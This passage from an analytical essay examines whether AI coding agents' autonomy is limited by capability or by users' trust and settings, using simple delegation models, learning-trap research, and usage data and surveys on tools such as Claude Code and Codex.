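| 0 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.773 | 0.755 |
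| 5 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.902 |

After ten periods the two programmers are practically identical. Without the trial, a gap of 0.07 between their opinions would have grown to 0.25, and one agent would have become much more reliable than the other. So the same agent can settle at different levels of autonomy with users who have the same tasks and standards, and a brief trial can have a lasting effect. A more sceptical user needs more trials. Someone who starts at *b* = 0.5 reaches 0.64 after one trial and 0.72 after two.

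Changes to the product can also start or stop delegation. If an undo function lowers *t* to 0.6 for one period, the second programmer delegates and *b* rises to 0.7125. The developer could then remove the function without losing the user. If an administrator locks the permissions, the first programmer stops delegating, even though *r* and *b* are unchanged and still above *t*.

In practice, developers usually learn from many users at once, so an agent improves even if its own user refuses to delegate to it. After ten periods of other people's use, the second programmer's agent would have *r* = 0.91, while *b* would still be 0.65. Refusing would then be a bigger mistake than before, but easier to correct, because a single trial would raise *b* to 0.79.

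### Early failures and learning traps

In this model, people correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. If an agent is stuck at *r* = 0.65 and cannot improve, a programmer who starts with *b* = 0.72 delegates once, *b* falls to 0.685, and the programmer rightly stops. But a programmer who underestimates a good agent, and so doesn't delegate to it, never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

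*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the hot stove effect, in which someone who has been burned avoids stoves from then on and so never finds out which ones are cold. The paper shows that reluctance to try new things, often attributed to temperament or culture, can come from learning itself, because a learner who repeats whatever has worked will drop options that started badly.

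The timing of a failure can therefore matter more than its size. Suppose the agent fails badly once, and this lowers the first programmer's *b* by an extra 0.1. If the failure happens in any of the first three periods, *b* ends that period below 0.7 and the programmer gives up. If it happens in the fourth, *b* ends that period at 0.716 instead of 0.816 and the programmer carries on.

Real users more often cut back than stop altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that cutting back is enough to produce the bias. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and each user tries it on two tasks. Those who see two successes hand over ten more tasks, and everyone else hands over one more. The first group records an average success rate of 83% and the second 56%. The average across all users is about 74%, even though every user has counted correctly. It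 falls below 80% because users with an unlucky start try too few further tasks to offset it, whereas ten more tasks bring the lucky users' records close to the true rate.

In Denrell's example, the payoffs average zero, and learners take ten more samples after a good start but only one more after a bad start. About 59% end with a negative average. Ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but Denrell proves that most of them still end up too pessimistic when payoffs and starting beliefs follow bell curves. A minority who are too optimistic by a larger margin balance them out. The bias fades as the number of samples grows, so a programmer who gives an agent dozens of small fixes a week will probably avoid it, while one who migrates a database once a year may not.

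The trap can also affect a whole category of work. Rich and Gureckis's *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* shows by simulation that a similar bias can arise when people attend to only some features of what they are judging. Suppose an agent fails to migrate databases that have no documentation, and a programmer concludes that it fails on all migrations. The programmer then stops delegating migrations and never sees the agent succeed on documented databases.

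Users who learn more slowly react less to each result, so they are less likely to quit after an unlucky start. Denrell and March point out that slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. With an agent stuck at *r* = 0.6, a user who starts at *b* = 0.8 and moves halfway each time stops after two periods, while one who moves a quarter of the way stops after three. Slow learning also doesn't help someone who starts out too sceptical. If the second programmer moved only a quarter of the way to *r*, it would take two imposed trials instead of one. The participants studied by Biswas and colleagues moved their estimates about half as far as Bayesian updating prescribes.

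### Seeing the agent work without relying on it

The trap depends on the user learning about the agent only by using it. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) builds this condition into a model of people who supervise industrial machinery. In the model, an operator's belief about the automation's capability moves towards the true level whenever the operator can observe it, and trust follows that belief with a delay. The operator compares trust in the automation with confidence in doing the job by hand, and switches methods only when the difference is large enough. Two operators with the same trust and confidence can therefore behave differently if they were already using different methods.

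Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controls. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so this was not an independent test.

In the fitted settings, the speed at which belief changed also depended on the display. Belief moved halfway to the true capability at each step for operators who heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, but only a tenth of the way for those who heard meaningless noise. The steps in the two models do not represent the same length of time, but if the second programmer's *b* moved a tenth of the way per period, one imposed trial would raise it only from 0.65 to 0.66, and passing 0.7 would take four trials.

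Gao and Lee then simulated a fault that someone later repairs. After the repair, operators went back to the automation if they could see how well it was doing while they worked by hand, just as air traffic controllers can watch radar without acting on it. Operators who could judge the automation only by running it, as with a photocopier's sorter, tended to stay with manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust recovered fully in some earlier experiments and not in others.

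A coding agent is normally like the sorter, but a firm can make it more like the radar by letting it migrate a copy of the database while the programmer does the real migration. If the second programmer watched one such run, and the agent learned nothing from it, *b* would move halfway from 0.65 to 0.75, reaching 0.7, which is enough to start delegating.

Forgetting can also end a trap. In Gao and Lee's model, the belief of an operator who can't observe the automation drifts slowly back towards where it started. If the first programmer gave up after a failure in the first period, and *b* then recovered a fiftieth of the remaining distance to 0.72 each period, it would pass 0.7 again after 64 periods. This wouldn't help the second programmer, whose starting belief was already below *t*.

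*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who has more precise information for the next decision each time they accept an opportunity, but who forgets what they learned after a single rejection and returns to their starting level of information. Something similar may happen to programmers who stop using an agent for several months, since its developer may have replaced the model in the meantime and they would have to relearn what it does well.

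### Other people's opinions and choices

Users also hear about agents from one another. Suppose that, each period, the second programmer moves *b* a fifth of the way towards the opinion of the first, who is using an agent successfully. The second programmer's *b* rises from 0.65 to 0.67, 0.69 and then 0.71, and they start delegating without any trial. But if the first programmer has just given up after a bad failure and puts *b* at 0.6475, a third programmer who was about to start at 0.71 drops to 0.6975 and never does, so one failure has stopped two people. Denrell notes a similar effect in online reviews, where bad reviews last longer than good ones if people avoid badly reviewed products and review only what they buy.

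Other people's choices can also change *t*. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a "delegation lock-in" in which careful users give up checking because most others have chosen speed and refusing would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a success saves the second programmer 30 minutes and a failure loses 70, so that *t* = 0.7. If working by hand also means falling behind colleagues, a disadvantage equivalent to losing 10 minutes, delegating gains 40 minutes when it succeeds and loses 60 when it fails. *t* then falls to 0.6, and the programmer starts delegating with no change in the agent or in *b*.

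Hila's paper is theoretical and has no data, but it includes an effect that the small model leaves out. Hila expects the quality of delegated work to fall once use passes some level, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to notice them. People may keep delegating anyway, because the advantage of matching others grows as more people delegate. If the value of quality fell from 0.9 for a lone user to 0.7 under universal use, while the value of matching others rose from 0 to 0.3, each person would value delegating at 1.0, more than the lone user did.

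Trust can also make the agent worse by removing the pressure to keep it good. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. Developers choose between a safe system and a cheaper, unsafe one. Users choose whether to adopt the system and how often to check on it, and checking lowers their payoff. The paper treats trust as checking less often, which is a behavior rather than a belief.

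This game can have two opposite stable outcomes under the same conditions. Suppose a user gains 4 by adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 by adopting an unsafe one. A developer gains 4 if its system is adopted, spends 0.5 to make it safe, and pays a penalty of 1 if an unsafe system is adopted. If everyone adopts and all systems are safe, each developer earns 3.5 and would earn only 3 with an unsafe system. If nobody adopts and all systems are unsafe, everyone earns nothing. A developer who switched to safety would then lose 0.5, and a user who adopted would lose 0.8, so neither has a reason to change. Users in this second outcome are right to refuse the system, and developers gain nothing by making it safe while nobody uses it.

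When Bashir and colleagues set the penalty below the cost of safety, the result depended on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, users stopped checking once developers behaved well, developers then cut corners, and users started checking again, in a repeating cycle. At a cost of 1, adoption collapsed. The game models developers' incentives, not their technical ability, and treats all users as alike, so it doesn't predict how any particular product will fare. It shows that more trust need not lead to more reliability, although it always does in the small model.

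### Does only capability matter in the long run?

One position is that these feedbacks don't matter for long. People learn how reliable an agent is and delegate once it is reliable enough, so in the long run only capability limits autonomy.

The first premise is roughly right for people who keep using an agent and can see its mistakes, although they may learn slowly. But the position also requires everyone to get the necessary experience, and the second programmer doesn't. That programmer's *b* stays at 0.65 however long the model runs, even though the agent is good enough.

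A defender can answer that nobody is trapped forever, because people change jobs, try things out of curiosity and get instructions from employers. One trial is enough to escape. If the second programmer had a 5% chance of a trial in each period, the chance of having had at least one would be about 50% after 14 periods and 95% after 59. The trap would then be only a delay, and escaping it would get easier if other people's use had improved the agent in the meantime.

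Separating capability from willingness works well for one reluctant user of a popular agent, but less well where refusal itself keeps the agent's performance poor, as it might if hospitals as a group kept agents away from treatment decisions. Suppose *r* and *b* are both 0.65 and only the user's own tasks improve the agent. A single trial raises *r* to 0.685 and *b* to 0.67, and the user stops again. Delegation continues only after three trials. With a 5% chance of a trial per period, that takes 60 periods on average, or five years if a period is a month. A delay that long matters for a two-year forecast.

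The position also requires *t* to remain reachable, but it is not reachable for the programmer who enjoys migrations too much to delegate them.

### Is the question a mistake?

Another response to the feedbacks is to give up the question, on the grounds that autonomy is jointly produced and it makes no sense to ask which factor limits it. Anthropic's description of autonomy as "co-constructed" can be read this way, though Anthropic also argues that there is a deployment overhang.

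One factor can still be the limit at a given moment. When the second programmer refuses to delegate, raising *b* from 0.65 to 0.7 would start delegation, but raising *r* from 0.75 to 0.9 while *b* stayed at 0.65 would not.

The strongest objection to separating the two limits is that nobody can change one factor and hold the others constant. The imposed trial, for example, raised both *r* and *b*. Within a single period, though, the two effects can be separated. Seeing the agent as it already was raised the programmer's *b* by 0.05, and the agent's improvement during the trial raised it by another 0.0125. The first increase was enough to reach *t*, and the run on a copy of the database would have produced only that increase.

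The reply is much stronger over ten periods. The first programmer's *b* rises from 0.72 to 0.90. It could not have passed 0.75 without the agent improving, and the agent would not have improved without the programmer delegating. Any split of the rise above 0.75 between the two would be arbitrary, for the reason Lewontin gave in his example of the wall and the mortar. Joint production is therefore a good objection to dividing credit for past growth, but it does not settle what is preventing the next step.

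### An answer for one task, one user and one time

On the remaining view, the factors shape each other but are still distinct, so the question has an answer for a given task, user and time. Hila similarly says that trust, noticed errors and the burden of checking are highly correlated in practice but "can in principle vary independently". Gao and Lee found that the capabilities of the automatic and manual controls "jointly determined" operators' reliance, but they could set each one separately in their model.

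The test with corrected beliefs identifies one limit in each case. Trust limits the second programmer, who would delegate if told the true *r*. Ability limits a user with *r* and *b* both at 0.65, who still wouldn't delegate. The settings limit the first programmer under the administrator's lock. The limit can change within a period or two, as it does for the second programmer after one trial.

The hardest case for this position is the user with *r* and *b* at 0.65. The test identifies ability as the limit, but three periods of delegation would make the agent good enough and show the user that it was. With a gain of 30 minutes per success and a loss of 70 per failure, the user would lose an average of 5 minutes in the first period and 1.5 in the second, then start to gain and be ahead overall by the fifth. The user's unwillingness to lose 6.5 minutes therefore also limits this agent's autonomy.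 The non-adopters in Bashir and colleagues' game raise the same difficulty for a whole population. Their beliefs are accurate, so there is nothing to correct, but the system is poor partly because nobody uses it.

The position can still hold if it also specifies how far ahead to count the effects. Delegating only the next task would not be worthwhile because the agent isn't good enough yet, but delegating for the next five periods would be. Over that longer span, the obstacle is the user's unwillingness to accept early losses. The two answers are compatible because they concern different choices. A firm might reasonably address this unwillingness by covering its staff's losses during a trial, which would make no sense if the agent's ability were the only limit.

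This is the most defensible of the three positions, but each of its answers covers only one user and one task. A firm with 200 staff and ten kinds of task has 2,000 such combinations, and "capability is the bottleneck" is at best true of most of them. The number for which it is true would also change as some people's results changed other people's opinions. An answer can also exist without anyone being able to find it. The second programmer and the user whose agent really is at 0.65 both put *b* at 0.65, and neither delegates anything. Their usage records would be identical, although the programmer needs a trial and the other user needs a better agent.

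## What usage data and surveys show

Records of people who delegate are more informative than records of people who refuse. The most complete public records of delegation come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic concluded that greater capability was not the only reason agents were running for longer, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

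### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

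An independent dataset gives similar figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, so Anthropic's mode that generates output 2.5 times faster could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes. Waiting makes a turn longer. *AI Agent Autonomy* by jellyfishresearch, the newsletter of a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

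### Does smooth growth rule out capability as the only cause?

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that if capability alone drove autonomy, turns would lengthen sharply with each new model. It suggests that heavy users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

But a better model alone can produce a smooth curve if people switch to it gradually. Suppose that 0.5 in every 1,000 turns last over 45 minutes with an old model and 1.5 in every 1,000 with a new one. If a tenth of all turns move to the new model each week, the overall rate rises by 0.1 per 1,000 a week and reaches 1 per 1,000 after five weeks, which makes the 99.9th percentile 45 minutes. The software around the model also improves daily, so *r* can rise steadily between releases.

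Changes in who uses the product can move the curve too. Suppose experienced users exceed 45 minutes in 2 of every 1,000 turns and newcomers never do. When experienced users take half of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers cut that share to a quarter, the percentile falls, although nobody has changed how they work. Anthropic gives the arrival of new users as a likely reason the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, since the number of users doubled by mid-February.

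It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, turns may have been longer in December partly because hobby projects had lower stakes and people could let the agent run. The work also changed over a longer period. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. People may have brought the agent more valuable work because they trusted it more, or because it had become able to do that work.

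Later data look less smooth. In the jellyfishresearch data, the 99.9th percentile turn length for Claude Opus 4.7 started low in mid-March 2026, jumped above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The newsletter credits the new model with extending how long agents can run, but the figure for the older Opus 4.6 had held at around 70 to 100 minutes, so the new model ended up within the same range. Early adopters may have tried Opus 4.7 on their biggest jobs first, which could explain the temporary jump.

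Smooth growth is therefore weak evidence that capability was not the only cause. Even if trust did contribute, that would not show that models could handle more autonomy than they had, because users could have been giving agents more autonomy than the agents could reliably handle.

### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic compares METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with its own 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

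The gap could disappear if both figures were converted to the same unit, such as the agent's running time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The factor of seven is hypothetical, but it fits METR's finding that agents work several times faster than people.

The success rate matters as much as the unit. A programmer with *t* = 0.9 cannot rely on an agent for tasks that it completes 50% of the time. If the same agent reached 90% only on tasks that take a human 30 minutes, it would finish those in about four minutes, and the programmer would be wrong to leave it alone for 42 minutes. The longer turn might be reasonable for a programmer with a good undo function and *t* = 0.5.

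METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and no real consequences, which overstates the agent's ability and makes the overhang look too large. The usage figure reflects only the most ambitious turn in a thousand, which makes the overhang look too small, because typical use falls much further short of five hours. But most turns are short partly because most requests are small, such as renaming a variable, which takes seconds however much the user trusts the agent.

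OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for coding and other work, come closer to METR's unit. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. They sampled 0.1% of individual users who allowed training on their data. The share who sent at least one request estimated at over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026, and the share who sent one estimated at over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

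So by May about a quarter of these users had at least tried to hand over a day's work, which is evidence against a general refusal to delegate. But the figures count requests, and someone who asks for an eight-hour job may stop the agent after five minutes. Also, the more requests a user sends, the larger their largest one tends to be. If 2% of requests are for long jobs, a user who sends 10 requests has an 18% chance of asking for at least one long job, and a user who sends 30 has a 45% chance. Heavier use could therefore explain part of the rise even if what people are willing to delegate hasn't changed.

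### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic found that experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but notes that some users may just have changed a default they never liked.

The study also compares different people. It covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show that experience changed their minds, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about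 shell commands.

Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Longer turns could produce the same rise with no change in attention, because they leave more time to interrupt. If users are equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, doubling the length of a turn raises the rate from 5% to nearly 10%. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

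Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed, so an interruption does not always mean that the agent has failed.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested missing credentials or access. An agent without a password it needs cannot continue, however capable it is and however much the user trusts it.

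Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while it asked for clarification in only about 3%. This is the opposite of Anthropic's finding that the agent limits itself more than people limit it. Both studies may be right about their own users, since Baumann and colleagues' sample came from open-source developers who chose to share their logs, and most of it is more recent than Anthropic's. Still, Anthropic's finding may not hold generally.

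Most correction in the open-source sessions came after a turn had ended. Users responded to the results of about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, and did so about as often when the agent wrote almost all the code. Turn length and interruption rate don't measure this, because an agent can run for ten minutes without interruption and produce work that the user then corrects or rejects.

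Anthropic's figures on its own staff are better evidence of growing ability than of an overhang. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic counts this as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. But people correct a more reliable agent less often even if they are no more willing to delegate, and the doubled success rate suggests that the agent became more reliable.

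### The same model in different hands

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, people with the same model would use it in similar ways, but they did not. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output of OpenAI's staff, compared with 63.3% for other organisations and 16.5% for individual users.

The contrast between OpenAI and its client organisations is clearest in legal work. In January, OpenAI's legal staff hardly used Codex. In functions like theirs, Codex's share of output reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. At client organisations, the average legal user generated only 1.9% of their output with Codex in June.

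The model can't explain that difference, but willingness is only one of several remaining explanations. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, can learn from expert colleagues and often work close to the systems they use. The software also improved during those months. The share of output compares Codex with ChatGPT, so it does not measure how much the agent did before someone checked its work.

The same model can also be more reliable for one user than for another. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a model rated how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. On comparable work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An expert may therefore let the agent go further because they correctly judge that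 *r* is higher, without being more trusting than a novice.

### Limits that developers set

Many users never choose how far an agent may go because its developers have already set the limit. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in production or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a largely fixed sequence of tasks.

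Reliability was the developers' main challenge, and they deliberately limited autonomy to manage it. That may have been the right judgement, in which case the limit was the agents' capability. If a team wants 90% of unsupervised runs to be free of errors, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right can work for ten steps, and one that gets 98% right can work for five.

But the right cap changes as models improve. An agent that gets 99.8% of steps right could run for about 50 steps, so a team that still stops it at five is holding it back. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so the data cannot show whether teams raised their caps as models improved. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks, and may not have known how much better a new model was at their own work. A new model can also make a working system worse, and one team kept older models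 running because upgrades broke its agent's workflow.

Checking an agent's work is another obstacle. Coding agents can run tests, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may not learn of a mistake until a payment is lost or a patient has to wait. A larger *k* raises *t*, so an agent needs a higher *r* in insurance than in software before it is worth using unsupervised. This may help explain why software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's API.

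The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and only 60 respondents answered the question about steps. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### What people say they want to hand over

Researchers can survey people about their willingness to delegate before they delegate anything. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts separately rated how well AI could do those tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks and divides them into four zones.

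| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers do not** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Capability should be the limit on autonomy in the "R&D opportunity" zone, and willingness should be the limit in the "red light" zone. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of tasks, but their wishes correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

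This is weaker evidence that the two factors are separate than it looks, because the wording of the question helped to separate them. The question began "If an AI system can do this task for you completely" and then asked how much the worker would want that, so workers were supposed to set aside any doubts about ability. Their answers therefore mostly reflected whether they wanted to keep the task, and they were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs. In the delegation rule, such feelings reduce *G*. The ratings do not measure whether a worker would hand a task to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

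In recorded interviews, 28.0% of workers voiced fears or concerns about using AI in their daily work. The most common was distrust of its accuracy, capability or reliability, which 45.0% of this group mentioned (about 13% of all workers), compared with 23.0% who feared losing their jobs. The workers voiced these doubts in answer to a different question, so they may still have accepted the survey's assumption that AI could do a task "completely" when they rated it. But "completely" can mean "without help" as well as "correctly", so some may have rated a task low because they expected the AI to get it wrong.

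The experts' ratings are out of date. They were made in early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. By November 2026 the figure was roughly a working week, so many tasks in the "R&D opportunity" zone have probably moved to "green light". The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, which would make any real correlation between desire and capability look weaker than it is.

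Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked nearly the same question about everyday life. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI said how much of each of nine tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The tasks included booking travel and getting help with emotional distress. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 4, and travel averaged 2.40 while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51.

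Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points of desired automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 fewer. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

The strong link between trust and desired automation is surprising because the question assumes that the AI can do the whole task. Respondents may have ignored that assumption, or they may have considered more than *b*, such as whether the agent would act in their interests. They also rated both trust and desired automation in one sitting, about hypothetical agents, so part of the link may reflect a general impression of each scenario.

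Fulfilment has a smaller effect, but it is more useful for separating capability from willingness. Someone who values doing a task personally, like the programmer who enjoys migrations, may keep it no matter how good the agent is or how much they trust it.

Respondents also distinguished between doing the work and deciding what to do. Only 15.0% of answers asked the AI to do the entire task. One person wrote that they wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. Claude Code users similarly made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's June analysis. Confirming an appointment takes a few seconds, so people may keep asking for that step long after they stop doubting the agent.

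## Evidence that could isolate one factor

Suppose a firm's staff delegate 30% of their tasks to an agent this year, up from 10% last year, and the agent's success rate has risen from 80% to 87%. Staff may have delegated more because the agent improved, or the agent may have improved because heavier use gave the developer the data to improve it. These figures alone can't show how much each effect contributed.

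Suppose each extra point of reliability leads staff to delegate 2 percentage points more of their tasks, and each extra point of delegation raises reliability by 0.2 points. If a new model adds 3 points of reliability, staff delegate 6 points more, which adds 1.2 points of reliability, which adds 2.4 points of delegation, and so on, until reliability is up 5 points and delegation is up 10. If a training course instead makes staff delegate 6 points more at any given reliability, delegation also ends up 10 points higher, but reliability rises by only 2.

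Dividing the change in delegation by the change in reliability gives 2 for the new model, which is the true effect of reliability on delegation, and 5 for the course, which is wrong. If both happened in one year, as at the firm above, delegation would rise by 20 points and reliability by 7, and the ratio of about 2.9 would not measure any real effect.

The new model and the course are useful in the same way as the frost in the coffee market. The model shows how staff respond to reliability, and the course shows how reliability responds to use (2 points for every 10 points of use, or 0.2). In both cases, the analyst has to know from outside the data that the event directly changed only one factor.

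A developer's decision to start using an agent rarely meets that condition. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code, worked in more programming languages after they began using Claude Code. But someone may install Claude Code because they have already decided to write an application in an unfamiliar language. About two thirds of the increase remained when the analysis left out every change Claude had co-written, and the paper still calls its estimates associations.

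*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compares projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption. This controls for lasting differences between projects, but not for other changes that coincide with adoption. The study also measures outcomes by speed and code quality, which don't show how much the agent did alone.

### Reliability on the tasks people kept

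A firm sees an agent's results only on the tasks that people chose to delegate, so *r* is affected by what researchers call the selective labels problem. Courts have the same problem, because they find out whether a defendant will flee only if the judge releases that defendant.

Suppose a firm has 40 routine tasks and 60 hard ones, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the routine tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Staff delegate only the routine tasks, so the agent's observed success rate is 90%, although it would be 66% if they delegated everything. A new model then succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 70% of hard ones, and staff delegate all 100 tasks. The observed success rate falls to 80%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

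The firm could instead run the agent on a random sample of the tasks that staff kept, using copies so that failures do no harm. The sample has to be fairly large. If the agent succeeds on 14 of 20 such tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%, while 140 successes out of 200 would narrow the range to about 64% to 76%.

Participants can bias a randomized experiment by not finishing their assigned tasks. In an experiment reported in METR (2026), developers submitted tasks and METR randomly assigned some of them to be done without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish those tasks, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the average time for the remaining manual tasks would be too low, and the experiment would underestimate how much time AI saves. METR thinks its central estimate is probably a bad proxy for the real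 effect.

An employer can decide which tasks go to an agent instead of leaving that choice to its staff. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent that answered standard enquiries, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers' opinions of the agent did not determine which chats it received, so the comparison includes chats that a sceptical worker would have kept. Chats became shorter, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, but they gave the agent's chats substantially lower ratings. Supervisors' interventions helped when the agent had met a technical problem it could not solve, but were much less effective once a customer was already frustrated.

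The company still selected the work, though, and counted fewer than 10% of chats as suitable for the agent. Customers rated only 17% of all chats. The experiment measures how well a supervised agent did in 2024 on work the company thought it could do. It does not show whether the workers would have chosen to use it.

### Four experiments

Each of the following experiments changes one thing for a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else.

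| Experiment | What stays the same | Result that would point to a limit | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model without telling users | Settings, product and, at first, *b* | The agent gets further with the same requests: ability | Users notice and change how they work |
| Randomise the default permissions on one model | *r* and, at first, *b* | People keep the freer default and results stay good: the settings. They switch back: their own willingness | Users read the default as a recommendation, or the new mode also changes *r* |
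| Randomise information about the agent's record | *r*, settings and stakes | Delegation rises and results stay good: trust. Users believe the record and still refuse because *r* is below *t*: ability | Users don't believe the record, or it covers different tasks |
| Randomise an undo function or compensation for errors | The model and, at first, *b* | Delegation rises: the cost of failure | Users take the offer as a sign of quality, or check less |

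**Changing the model.** Users act on *b*, so improving the model without telling them can't at first change what they delegate, but it can change how far the agent gets with those tasks. If runs lengthen immediately, the old model's ability was limiting them. If nothing changes for a month and then delegation rises, users needed time to discover the improvement. If nothing ever changes, either *r* is still below *t* or something else, such as an administrator's restriction, is limiting autonomy.

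Users may adapt without knowing that anything has changed. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing instructions for an image generator, with at least ten tries each. Unknown to them, some had OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the stronger DALL-E 3. The second group came closer to the target. Running the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 recovered 51% of that gain. The other 49% came from people changing their instructions to suit the stronger model.

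The study measured how closely generated images matched a target and involved no delegation, but its replay method would work for agents. A developer could rerun last month's requests on the new model to measure the model's contribution alone, then compare the results with what users get once they have adapted. The 51% share attributed to the model also depends on counting the change of model before the change in prompts. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 3 through DALL-E 2 could give a different split if the two factors interact.

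Developers often change the product along with the model, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's VS Code and AI teams, describes randomised tests of the suggestions that Copilot offers as a programmer types. One test introduced a new model together with changes to the editor, and users dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another, the model stayed the same but the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored, and dismissals fell by 22.40%. This fall can be attributed to the design change, though part of it is automatic, because nobody can dismiss a suggestion that doesn't reappear.

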